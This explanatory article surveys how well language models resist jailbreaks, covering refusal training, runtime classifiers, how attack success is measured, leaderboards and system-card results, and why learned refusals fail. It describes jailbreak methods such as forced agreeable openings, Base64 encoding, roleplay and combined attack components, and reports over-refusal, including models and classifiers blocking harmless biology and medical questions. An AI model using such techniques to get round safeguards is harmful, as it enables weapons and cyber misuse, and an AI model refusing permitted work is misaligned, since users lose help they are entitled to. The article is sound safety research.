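# How Well Language Models Resist Jailbreaks: Learned Refusals and Runtime Safeguards

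## What refusal training is and what counts as a jailbreak

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. The companies that build these models train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a nerve agent or breaking into a hospital's network. Soon after chatbots reached the public, users found wordings that drew out the forbidden answers anyway, and these became known as jailbreaks. Resistance to jailbreaks now depends on both the refusals a model learned in training and runtime safeguards, which are checks that a company runs around the model while people use it.

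### How a model learns to refuse

Training starts from a network whose parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are random. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run huge quantities of text through the network and adjust the parameters so that it gradually gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one). *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports pretraining on about 6 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a base model as generally unsuited to practical use at this stage. The model has also absorbed whatever the text contained about toxins and malware, and ordinary pretraining does little to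 mark such material as off limits.

Developers then train the model on conversations in which an assistant replies well. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, still trains the model to predict the next token, but on different data. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on AI (NIST, 2025) describes a pipeline that uses large amounts of raw internet text for pretraining and a small, carefully made set of ideal replies for fine-tuning. Some of those replies politely refuse dangerous requests. After the model has trained on enough of them, a refusal becomes the most likely continuation of a request that resembles the ones in the examples.

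Preference training comes next. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, summarises the version that Ouyang and colleagues introduced at OpenAI in 2022. People compared several outputs for the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which one they would prefer. The language model then generated new answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a simpler method that doesn't use a reward model. It takes pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

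For refusal, the pairs can come from the model itself. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a procedure in which the model answers each harmful request three times. If one answer is a refusal and another is unsafe, the two form a pair, with the refusal marked as preferred and the unsafe answer as rejected. The training data also included short harmless requests, rewritten from harmful ones to keep the sentence frame and, where it sounded natural, some of the sensitive vocabulary. Without them, short requests beginning with words like "Write" or "Explain" would have appeared in the safety data almost only with refusals, and a model could have learned to refuse requests because of their form instead of their content.

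Safety training teaches a model what to decline and how by adjusting its parameters so that refusals are probable after some inputs and improbable after others. It doesn't add code that compares each request with a list of banned topics, and later training can shift the parameters again. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) examined Dolci, the fine-tuning and preference data behind Olmo 3, and found several examples that taught compliance with unsafe requests. Scores on standard safety tests fell after DPO on that data.

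How much refusal behaviour survives preference training also depends on the model's earlier training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) trained two copies of the same partly trained model on a final 500 million tokens each, one on web text and the other on safety-related text. Both then went through identical fine-tuning and preference training. The copy trained on safety-related text lost less of its refusal behaviour during preference training, even though its refusal rates were not uniformly higher at the start of that stage.

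Whether a model refuses also depends on chance. A model normally draws each token at random from the likely candidates, so it can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) took harmless requests that commercial models had refused once and sent each one four more times. About 10% of the requests that Claude Opus 5 had refused got a mixture of refusals and answers, compared with 15% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures change a good deal depending on how borderline replies are treated, and Jordan advises against using them to rank the models.

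### Jailbreaks and the layers of a hosted system

A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Many jailbreaks work for one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Universal jailbreaks matter more because someone with a serious project has many questions to ask and would otherwise need a new trick for each.

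The exact threshold varies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, requires success on more than 75% of test requests in at least one of five domains. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, considers whether the same added text works across many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields, and sets no percentage. Its example is "Do Anything Now", a text from the first months of ChatGPT that users could attach to almost any question.

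Jailbreaks come from the model's user, whereas prompt injections are hostile instructions that a third party has hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The victim of a prompt injection is often the user.

A request to a hosted model, one that runs on its provider's servers, can pass through several checks. First a classifier, a smaller model that labels text as allowed or harmful, reads the request and may block it. If the request gets through, the main model writes an answer or a refusal. Another classifier may then read the answer and withhold it or cut it short. Anthropic calls its own such classifiers constitutional classifiers. The provider also keeps records and may ban an account after a later review. NIST lists all of these measures and warns that classifiers can also be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect. An open-weight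 model, whose parameters anyone can download, comes with only its learned refusals, because whoever runs it decides whether to add other checks.

These layers are hard for users to tell apart, because either way they get no answer. Jordan separated them using the technical codes that providers return with each reply. Of 7,664 test requests, most of them harmless, Claude Opus 5's input classifier stopped 794 and the model itself refused another 790. About half of the requests that a user would say the model refused never reached it. On the same requests, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had no input blocks and refused 1,990 itself. A refusal rate measured on a hosted product therefore describes the whole system, and it may change because of a new classifier even if the model's training stays the same.

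### Measuring success

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate. They apply the jailbreak to a list of harmful requests and report the share that yield a harmful answer. The rate depends on how many tries they allow per request and what they count as a harmful answer.

The number of attempts matters because an attacker normally needs only one success. If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, ninety attempts succeed at least once about 60% of the time. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how unequal numbers of attempts can distort a comparison. An earlier paper had reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival, but the first figure was based on 392 answers per request and the second on only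 one.

Repeating a harmful request can even work in place of a jailbreak. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. With one answer per request, the success rate was zero. With a hundred answers per request, it was 50% under a strict grader and 100% under a grader that only checked that refusal phrases were absent.

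Early studies often graded jailbreaks by searching each answer for stock phrases of apology and counting everything else as a success, and many reported success rates close to 100%. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues checked the content of such answers. One paper had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

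Their replacement was a rubric, a written set of scoring instructions that another language model applies to each answer. The grader decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After converting those ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, it computes

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer with nothing in it.

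A jailbreak's measured success rate can depend heavily on the counting rule. Suppose a tester sends ten harmful requests using the same jailbreak and gets one answer to each. The loose rule counts every answer that is not a refusal as a success, while the strict rule counts only answers that score above 0.5.

| What the answer does | Number of answers | Specific, convincing (1 to 5) | Score | Loose rule | Strict rule |
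|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | 4 | not rated | 0 | failure | failure |
| Restates the request | 2 | 1, 1 | 0 | success | failure |
| Wanders into an unrelated story | 1 | 1, 2 | 0.125 | success | failure |
| Offers generalities | 2 | 2, 3 | 0.375 | success | failure |
| Gives detailed, usable help | 1 | 5, 4 | 0.875 | success | success |

The same ten answers give an attack success rate of 60% under the loose rule and 10% under the strict one. Lowering the strict rule's pass mark to 0.3 would raise its rate to 30%.

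Souly and colleagues compared phrase matching and the rubric with the judgements of five people, who labelled 1,361 answers produced under 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching rated the answers 0.48 too high on average, and the rubric 0.01 too high. Phrase matching also tended to reverse the human ranking of the jailbreaks, with a correlation of −0.39, while the rubric's ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human one.

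The reason appears to be that many jailbreaks make a model's answers worse while getting it to answer. Souly and colleagues ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained without refusals, so that only the quality of its answers could change. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin, and they also lowered GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions. The models of 2024 were still vulnerable. A tester who picked the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request would have scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on all three of the study's safety-trained models.

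Recent studies still get different attack success rates from different scoring rules. Nguyen and colleagues tested translation into rare languages on three small open-weight models and measured a success rate of 96.0% by phrase matching and 2.7% with a grader that followed the StrongREJECT rubric. In 31 of 50 answers, one of the models merely translated the request back into English. Phrase matching also miscounts refusals by current commercial models. Jordan found that it overstated the refusals of GPT-5 mini, which often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers, and understated those of Claude Opus 5, which tends to decline in a conversational tone.

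Strict graders make mistakes of their own. Timm and colleagues count a success only when three automated graders agree that an answer complies, stays on the subject and contains enough of the harmful content on a checklist. They compared the result with human labels for 600 answers. The graders wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attempts and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for what such errors do to a rate:

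measured rate = (share of real successes caught) × (true rate) + (share of failures wrongly passed) × (1 − true rate)

With the error rates of Timm and colleagues, a true jailbreak success rate of 50% would be measured as about 39%. This would understate the danger, whereas phrase matching exaggerated it. Comparisons between models are least reliable when a grader's errors differ from one model to another, because two equally vulnerable models can then receive different scores.

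The list of requests should be checked just as carefully. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a public set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that it included a question about how to use adult dating apps, which a model can answer without any failure of safety.

### Over-refusal

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but nobody would use it. Over-refusal is the rejection of harmless requests that look like harmful ones, which are false positives. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program. Training a model to refuse real threats more strongly tends to increase over-refusal too, because the two kinds of request share so much of their wording. Evaluations of any jailbreak defence therefore need to measure both the share of attacks it lets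 through and the share of legitimate requests it turns away.

Models now refuse few of the harmless requests in older tests. Jordan found that six current models refused under 3% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test set from 2023. On FalseReject, a newer and harder set, the same models refused between 15% and 45%.

Models refuse harmless requests more often in specialist subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) put twelve benign biology prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 five times each, and the model refused 92% of the time. Mistral Large 3 made the opposite error in the same test, refusing fewer than 1% of all biology prompts, including borderline and harmful ones.

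The outer layers can also over-refuse. On OR-Bench-Hard, another set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, Jordan attributes about three quarters of Claude Opus 5's refusals to the input classifier. The most extreme figures come from *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), which tested four models on diagnosing rare diseases, using RareBench. Three models refused no questions. Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked so many questions before the model wrote anything that its diagnostic score was based on six responses.

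## How jailbreak resistance has changed from one model generation to the next

The best-defended models of 2026 are much harder to jailbreak than the models of 2024, but the improvement is uneven. Combinations of well-known techniques still jailbreak some companies' recent models, and a model that withstands hours of attempts to get answers about biological weapons may answer other dangerous questions after ten minutes.

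### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has studied more than 30 advanced models, measures resistance partly by how long its experts take to break a model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts broke the first in about ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects.

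AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, even though it only counts jailbreaks that draw out forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would supply it. The second model's defences therefore made the attack about forty times slower but didn't prevent it.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a member of the AISI team, acknowledges that expert hours are a crude measure. The ten-minute figure depended on the attacker already knowing an attack that worked. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop anything like the second jailbreak. The comparison also involves only two models, so we can't infer from it how the typical model changed over those six months.

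Resistance varied as much between models and between subjects as it did over time. Davies reports that on one model the team needed about five hours to get answers on biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different companies, some took around 30 minutes to jailbreak and others around five hours. Open-weight models took very little time, since their users can easily remove the learned refusals.

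AISI gives two reasons why biology is better protected. Companies have built some monitoring models only for biology, and the most dangerous biological requests have few innocent uses, so blocking them rarely affects ordinary users. Even within a protected subject, AISI found that models answered some malicious requests directly, without a jailbreak.

The cost of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly, so dangerous abilities now limited to the leading models will later appear in cheaper models with weaker safeguards. AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable and widely used models give governments and defenders time to prepare before that happens.

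### Capability or investment

AISI found only a weak relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists jailbreaks, though many people once expected smarter models to see through them. The data came from a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan AI, a security company, in which people attacked a range of models. AISI took a selection of the attacks, measured how often they succeeded against each model, and compared the results with the models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Differences in GPQA score accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.097).

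Davies notes that more capable models tended to resist jailbreaks slightly better, but this trend was far too weak to explain a fortyfold gap between two models released six months apart. Davies attributes that gap to the companies' targeted spending on separate classifiers and on extra training against attacks.

The gap between subjects within one model is better evidence that investment was the cause than the weak correlation with capability. That correlation doesn't establish a cause, and GPQA is an imperfect measure of capability. If a model takes five hours to break on biology and ten minutes on another subject, its general capability is the same in both tests and can't explain the difference. The cause must be specific to biology, and the companies' dedicated defences are the obvious candidate.

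More capable models can be easier to attack if their defences don't improve too. AISI gives the example of an attacker who talks to the main model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't read.

### The FAR.AI leaderboard

AISI doesn't name the models it compares, but FAR.AI does. For its July 2026 leaderboard, FAR.AI tested every company's model with the same attacks. Timm and colleagues began by breaking jailbreaks, most of them public, into 67 components. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example inside a document with gaps for the model to complete. Another 21 add something around the request, such as a persona or a false claim of authority, 17 change its form, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. The team rewrote most of the components because companies tend to block the exact wording of widely circulated prompts.

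The components can form more than 100 million valid combinations. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 using their own judgement. There were 360 requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were technical questions whose content is harmful whatever the asker's purpose, and the other half openly stated a harmful aim.

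Testing every combination on every request would have taken 540,000 prompts per model, so the team eliminated weak combinations in stages. They first tested each combination on eight requests per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least half. They tested the remaining combinations on 24 new requests and again kept those that succeeded on at least half. They then tested what was left on all 72 requests in the domain and counted any combination that reached the 75% threshold as a universal jailbreak.

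| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The expert's results are more alarming than those from random combinations. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations worked as universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, and against Gemini 3.1 Pro 46% did, although the expert had not tailored them to either model. Many worked in three or more domains. The expert's combinations did best in the same domains as the random ones, which suggests that the expert mostly exploited the same weak points more efficiently.

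FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an even lower price of $24 for a universal jailbreak in cyber, Grok 4.5's weakest domain. These prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a real criminal would pay. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. If three in every thousand random combinations could break Claude Fable 5, a sample of 1,000 would still have no successes about 5% of the time. The test can therefore rule out common weaknesses of this kind but not rare ones.

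Timm and colleagues also tested the preceding models from three of the companies. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, as with the newer Anthropic and OpenAI models. The test was too easy for all four, so it can't show whether the newer models had improved.

Grok's resistance to jailbreaks improved in some respects and worsened in others between versions 4.3 and 4.5. The expert's combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and under random search it had more overall. AISI had described the same pattern in earlier models, with resistance improving first in biology.

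All of the leaderboard's attacks were static, meaning they did not change in response to the target's answers. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because each one needs a resource-intensive search against the live model, and they acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust targets. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore little evidence of how well those models resist an attacker who learns from each refusal.

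The grader also misses 23.6% of real jailbreaks, which makes the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. If it missed the same share of successful answers for every jailbreak, a jailbreak would have to work about 98% of the time to be measured at 75%. In biology, where it missed about a third of real successes, even a jailbreak that always worked would fall short. The share must have varied, since ten jailbreaks passed in biology against Grok 4.3. Still, a score of zero in biology could hide jailbreaks that work most of the time.

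FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with the results. Under this standard, no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks should reliably get usable help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues say a company can meet it with defences that other companies already use and have described publicly, including filters on requests and answers and monitors on the model's reasoning or activations. A model that fails is open to attacks that competitors have learned to stop, though passing doesn't mean that a model is secure.

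The standard supports AISI's explanation for the gains. Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced these defences with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so with ChatGPT Agent that July.

### Newer models against older attacks

Another way to measure progress is to replay the same attacks on successive models. 0DIN, which keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks, found that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. The last number is too low because 0DIN lost access to the model before finishing its tests. The fall from 130 to 91 between two ordinary releases is still an improvement against known attacks.

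In 2026, an independent researcher ran a broader comparison, testing one fixed jailbreak on 23 models from seven providers with 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. Only answers with the maximum StrongREJECT score counted as successful jailbreaks. The jailbreak succeeded on every request to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and on none to Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 5. There was no sign that an outside filter blocked the requests to Haiku 4.5, so its learned refusals alone seem to have been enough against this attack.

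The researcher ran most of the models both with and without reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a prompt before answering. Reasoning usually helped. It cut the jailbreak's success rate from 99.4% to 23.5% against Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and from about 20% to zero against its successor, Kimi K3. K3 explicitly identified the prompt as a jailbreak in most of its reasoning. Gemini 2.5 models, however, became less safe with reasoning, because they accepted the jailbreak at once and used the extra text to plan a more detailed harmful answer. Reasoning made Gemini models safer from Gemini 3 onwards. Reasoning seems to help only when a developer has trained the model to apply it to safety.

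A single jailbreak is a narrow test of a model. The researcher had been reporting this one to developers since September 2025, and some may have blocked it specifically. Grok 4.5 gave only one partly complete harmful answer to it, but it had the worst results on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

Replaying old attacks also fails to test a model against attacks that adapt. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three models rechecked every apparent success. Both Claude models resisted most attempts. Fixed methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the attacks that still succeeded were ones that revised themselves over several rounds.

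### What developers report

Companies publish their own results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports what share of a fixed set of jailbreaks on biology, violence and cybersecurity each model refused. OpenAI tested the models alone, without the classifiers used in its products.

| Subject of the attack | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
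|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 81.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 90.5% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 79.8% | 91.5% |

Part of the enormous jump in scores between generations comes from how OpenAI built the test. It had other AI models write prompts designed to get past earlier GPT models, so those older models were bound to do badly. A new model with different weaknesses could score much higher on this set without being more robust in general. OpenAI guarded against one version of this problem by taking half of the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data.

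OpenAI's other test is better evidence of a general gain. Attackers unlike those used in training held conversations with each model and changed their approach as it answered. A model passed only if it gave no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts. GPT-6 Astra again did better than its predecessors. The smaller GPT-6 Luna did too, although OpenAI suspects that some of Luna's high scores reflect a general tendency to refuse too much.

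GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than GPT-5.5 on most of the fixed sets of jailbreak prompts, and it did worse on one of the biology sets. For that release, OpenAI had concentrated on safeguards around the model, adding classifiers that check its activations for signs of cyber misuse. A company can therefore make its product harder to jailbreak while the model itself stays about as vulnerable as before. For Astra, OpenAI put more work into the model's own refusals.

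SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that studies biological risks, found a smaller improvement when it tested the complete system. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refused more of the harmless requests, 4.7% compared with 1%.

A newer model can also be slightly worse at refusing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released with two levels of safeguards. In its Mythos form, the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It also accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic kept the cyber classifiers on Fable 5.1, the public version, cautious enough to block some harmless requests, so that version relies less on the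 model itself to refuse harmful cyber requests.

### Why reports about the same model disagree

Accurate published claims about the same model can seem to contradict each other. According to CNAS, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. About two months later, Timm and colleagues tried 1,500 combinations on the same model and found none. OpenAI's system card then showed GPT-5.5 refusing only about one in nine high-risk biology attacks.

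These results come from different kinds of tests. AISI's experts can develop new attacks and revise them as they go, which FAR.AI's method did not allow. OpenAI tested the model without its runtime safeguards, using prompts designed to defeat it or related models, whereas FAR.AI attacked the hosted product with general-purpose attack combinations. OpenAI may also have fixed weaknesses in the meantime, since AISI reports the jailbreaks it finds and works with developers to fix them.

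The reports about Claude Fable 5 are harder to reconcile. Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* summarises the case for the June 2026 launch, including more than 1,000 hours of outside red-teaming and bug bounties that had found no universal jailbreak. Yet according to CNAS, Anthropic's model card reported that AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to long agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps.

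The two statements are compatible if AISI's jailbreak was not universal. CNAS calls the GPT-5.5 jailbreak universal but does not use that word for the Fable 5 one. It also proposes judging a jailbreak's breadth separately from its depth, which is whether it survives a long conversation or an agentic task as well as a single exchange. A jailbreak could keep working through days of agentic activity and still cover only a narrow range of requests. The statements are also compatible if the claim about 1,000 hours covered only the bug bounties and hired red-teamers, not AISI's work.

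SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak within days of the launch and that Anthropic denied it was a real one. Researchers at Amazon and other companies then reported another, which led to the model's temporary withdrawal. Anthropic described this second jailbreak as potentially "narrow" and "non-universal". 0DIN's 11 working bypasses date from the same period. Anthropic had put the model back into service by July, when FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks. That finding is consistent with the earlier reports, because a bypass that works on only a few requests would fall below the 75% threshold.

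Results also depend on how much access testers have. FAR.AI used the companies' ordinary programming interfaces. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI told four private red-teaming firms which safeguard layer had blocked each attempt, which makes jailbreaks easier to find. The firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock forbidden behaviour while leaving the model able to do the task well. OpenAI's own searches, which had access to the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits. One part of that effort used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on data-centre chips. OpenAI says it has since added mitigations, and it expects that some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model of this kind.

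Developers have begun to describe the severity of jailbreaks more exactly. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic has proposed rating cyber jailbreaks from CJS-0 to CJS-4, based partly on how much capability an attacker gains and how broad the gain is. Anthropic writes that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Claude Fable 5.1, which leaves open the possibility that less serious ones exist.

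## Three explanations of why learned refusals fail

A model can refuse a harmful request and then answer it when it is put in another form. Researchers trace this weakness to three features of training. The first, competing objectives, is that a model also learns to follow instructions and continue text plausibly, and either can conflict with refusing. The second, mismatched generalization, is that safety training covers far fewer kinds of input than pretraining does. The third, shallow alignment, is that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins.

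### Competing objectives

Following instructions and refusing harmful requests rarely conflict in ordinary use, but Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that a jailbreak can make them conflict. One jailbreak they tested asked the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic agreement. Models learn to follow harmless instructions, and this one looks harmless. Once the model has written the agreement, a refusal becomes unlikely, because enthusiastic agreement is seldom followed by a refusal in text. Another jailbreak set style rules that banned the usual wording of a refusal.

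If the conflict is what makes these jailbreaks work, removing it should stop them. Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with 32 requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. Without any jailbreak, GPT-4 gave a forbidden answer to one request. It answered seven with the agreeable opening, but only two when a neutral greeting replaced that opening. It answered eight under the rules against refusal wording, and none when those rules were reversed to encourage apologies.

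These are small numbers, and the team could see only GPT-4's answers, not its internal workings. Later studies looked for the conflict inside open-weight models. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one position in a text to another. The jailbreak it studied moved a phrase that invites continuation from inside the user's message to just after it, where the model's answer should start. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Deng's team identified "safety heads", which made the jailbreak succeed more often when switched off, and "continuation heads", which made it succeed less often. Amplifying three safety heads fivefold cut the success rate on one test set from 16.0% to 4.4%, and amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. The opposite results are partly built into the method,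 because the team sorted the heads by their effect on success. The size of the changes is more informative, given how few heads were amplified.

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) provides a sharper test. It compared a model's activations on harmful requests with those on harmless requests of the same topic and form. When roleplay turned a refusal into an answer, the activations still differed strongly at the request, but the difference weakened where the answer begins. Reversing selected changes at that point restored refusals. The model had therefore represented the harm, but roleplay had reduced its influence on the answer. This fits competing objectives better than a simple failure to recognize a disguised request. However, neither study traces the internal conflict to the training objectives that supposedly produced it.

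### Mismatched generalization

In pretraining, a model learns to read many kinds of text that its safety training doesn't cover. It may follow a harmful request in one of those forms because it hasn't learned to refuse such requests. Wei and colleagues used requests encoded in Base64, a standard way of representing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models learn Base64 from the web, but their safety data probably include few refusals of encoded requests.

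When both the request and the answer were in Base64, GPT-4 gave forbidden answers to 34% of the 32 requests and Claude v1.3 to 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, because it usually couldn't understand the request. The more capable models were easier to jailbreak because they could read Base64 better, which is a distinctive prediction of mismatched generalization.

The strongest of the 30 methods combined unusual formats with conflicting instructions. It worked on 94% of the requests to GPT-4 and 81% of those to Claude v1.3, and it did about as well on 317 other requests the team had not seen while designing it. For each of the original 32 requests, at least one method worked on each model. Claude v1.3 resisted every roleplay jailbreak, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against harmful roleplay, but that training didn't protect it from the other methods. These rates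 may overstate the practical danger because Wei and colleagues counted any answer on the forbidden topic as a success, regardless of quality.

Learned refusals also fail for a logical reason. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that examples of safe behaviour fit two rules equally well: "be safe" and "be safe while condition E holds", where E is anything that was true throughout training. For example, E might be that requests are written in ordinary prose. More examples in ordinary prose can't rule out the second rule, and that rule doesn't require the model to be safe when a jailbreak makes E false.

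Recent tests have found that resistance is uneven, as this account predicts. *aiXamine* (2026) measured a 47-point gap in resistance between jailbreak styles, compared with 13.6 points between other kinds of unfamiliar input. Some styles may be stronger than others against any model, so a better test is whether broader safety training data improves resistance. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), training against one type of attack gave limited protection from others, whereas training against a mixture also protected the model from attacks and harmful topics that were not in the training data.

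It is harder to tell why combined jailbreaks work. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) raised the success rate against OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b from 14.3% with one technique to 71.4% with a combination. They argue that safety training had covered the techniques separately but not together. They also propose that the combination overloaded the model's reasoning about safety. The experiment does not separate these two explanations, and it was small, with 70 prompts in seven categories.

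### Why scale alone does not close the gap

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would still have both weaknesses, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Objectives compete because the preference training that OpenAI introduced in 2022 penalises a model for moving far from its base version and rewards it for predicting pretraining text well. A model of any size trained this way has to trade refusal against both. Mismatched generalization could get worse with scale, because larger models gain abilities, such as reading another cipher, that safety training must then cover. The team concluded that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't read Base64, for example, can't recognise a harmful request written in it.

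Targeted defences probably explain the later gains in resistance better than capability does, so those gains don't refute an argument about scale alone. More capable models were slightly more resistant in AISI's data, which is some evidence against the idea that scale makes models more vulnerable overall, though their developers may also have spent more on protecting them.

### Shallow alignment

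The third explanation concerns the answer instead of the request. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared base models with their safety-trained versions one token at a time. They took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. They then gave both versions of a model the same request and the opening part of its harmful answer, and recorded the probabilities each version assigned to the next token. Repeating this at every position in the answer showed where safety training had changed the model's predictions.

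The measure of change was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At position k it is

KL(k) = Σ p(v) × log[p(v) / q(v)]

where p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token v, q(v) is the base model's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions and grows as they differ. Suppose that only two tokens are possible at the start of an answer, one that begins a refusal and one that begins to help. If the safety-trained model gives them 95% and 5% and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 2.0 using natural logarithms. If both models give 60% and 40% at a later position, it is zero there.

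In the Llama 2 and Gemma models that Qi and colleagues tested, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Changing only the opening of an answer can be enough to make a model look safe. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers made its answers begin with an apology and a refusal. The rate for the Gemma base model fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have already learned from ordinary text to continue a refusal once it has begun.

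Training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has started a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't normally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal seldom starts a harmful answer, so the reward model has few chances to penalise it for continuing one.

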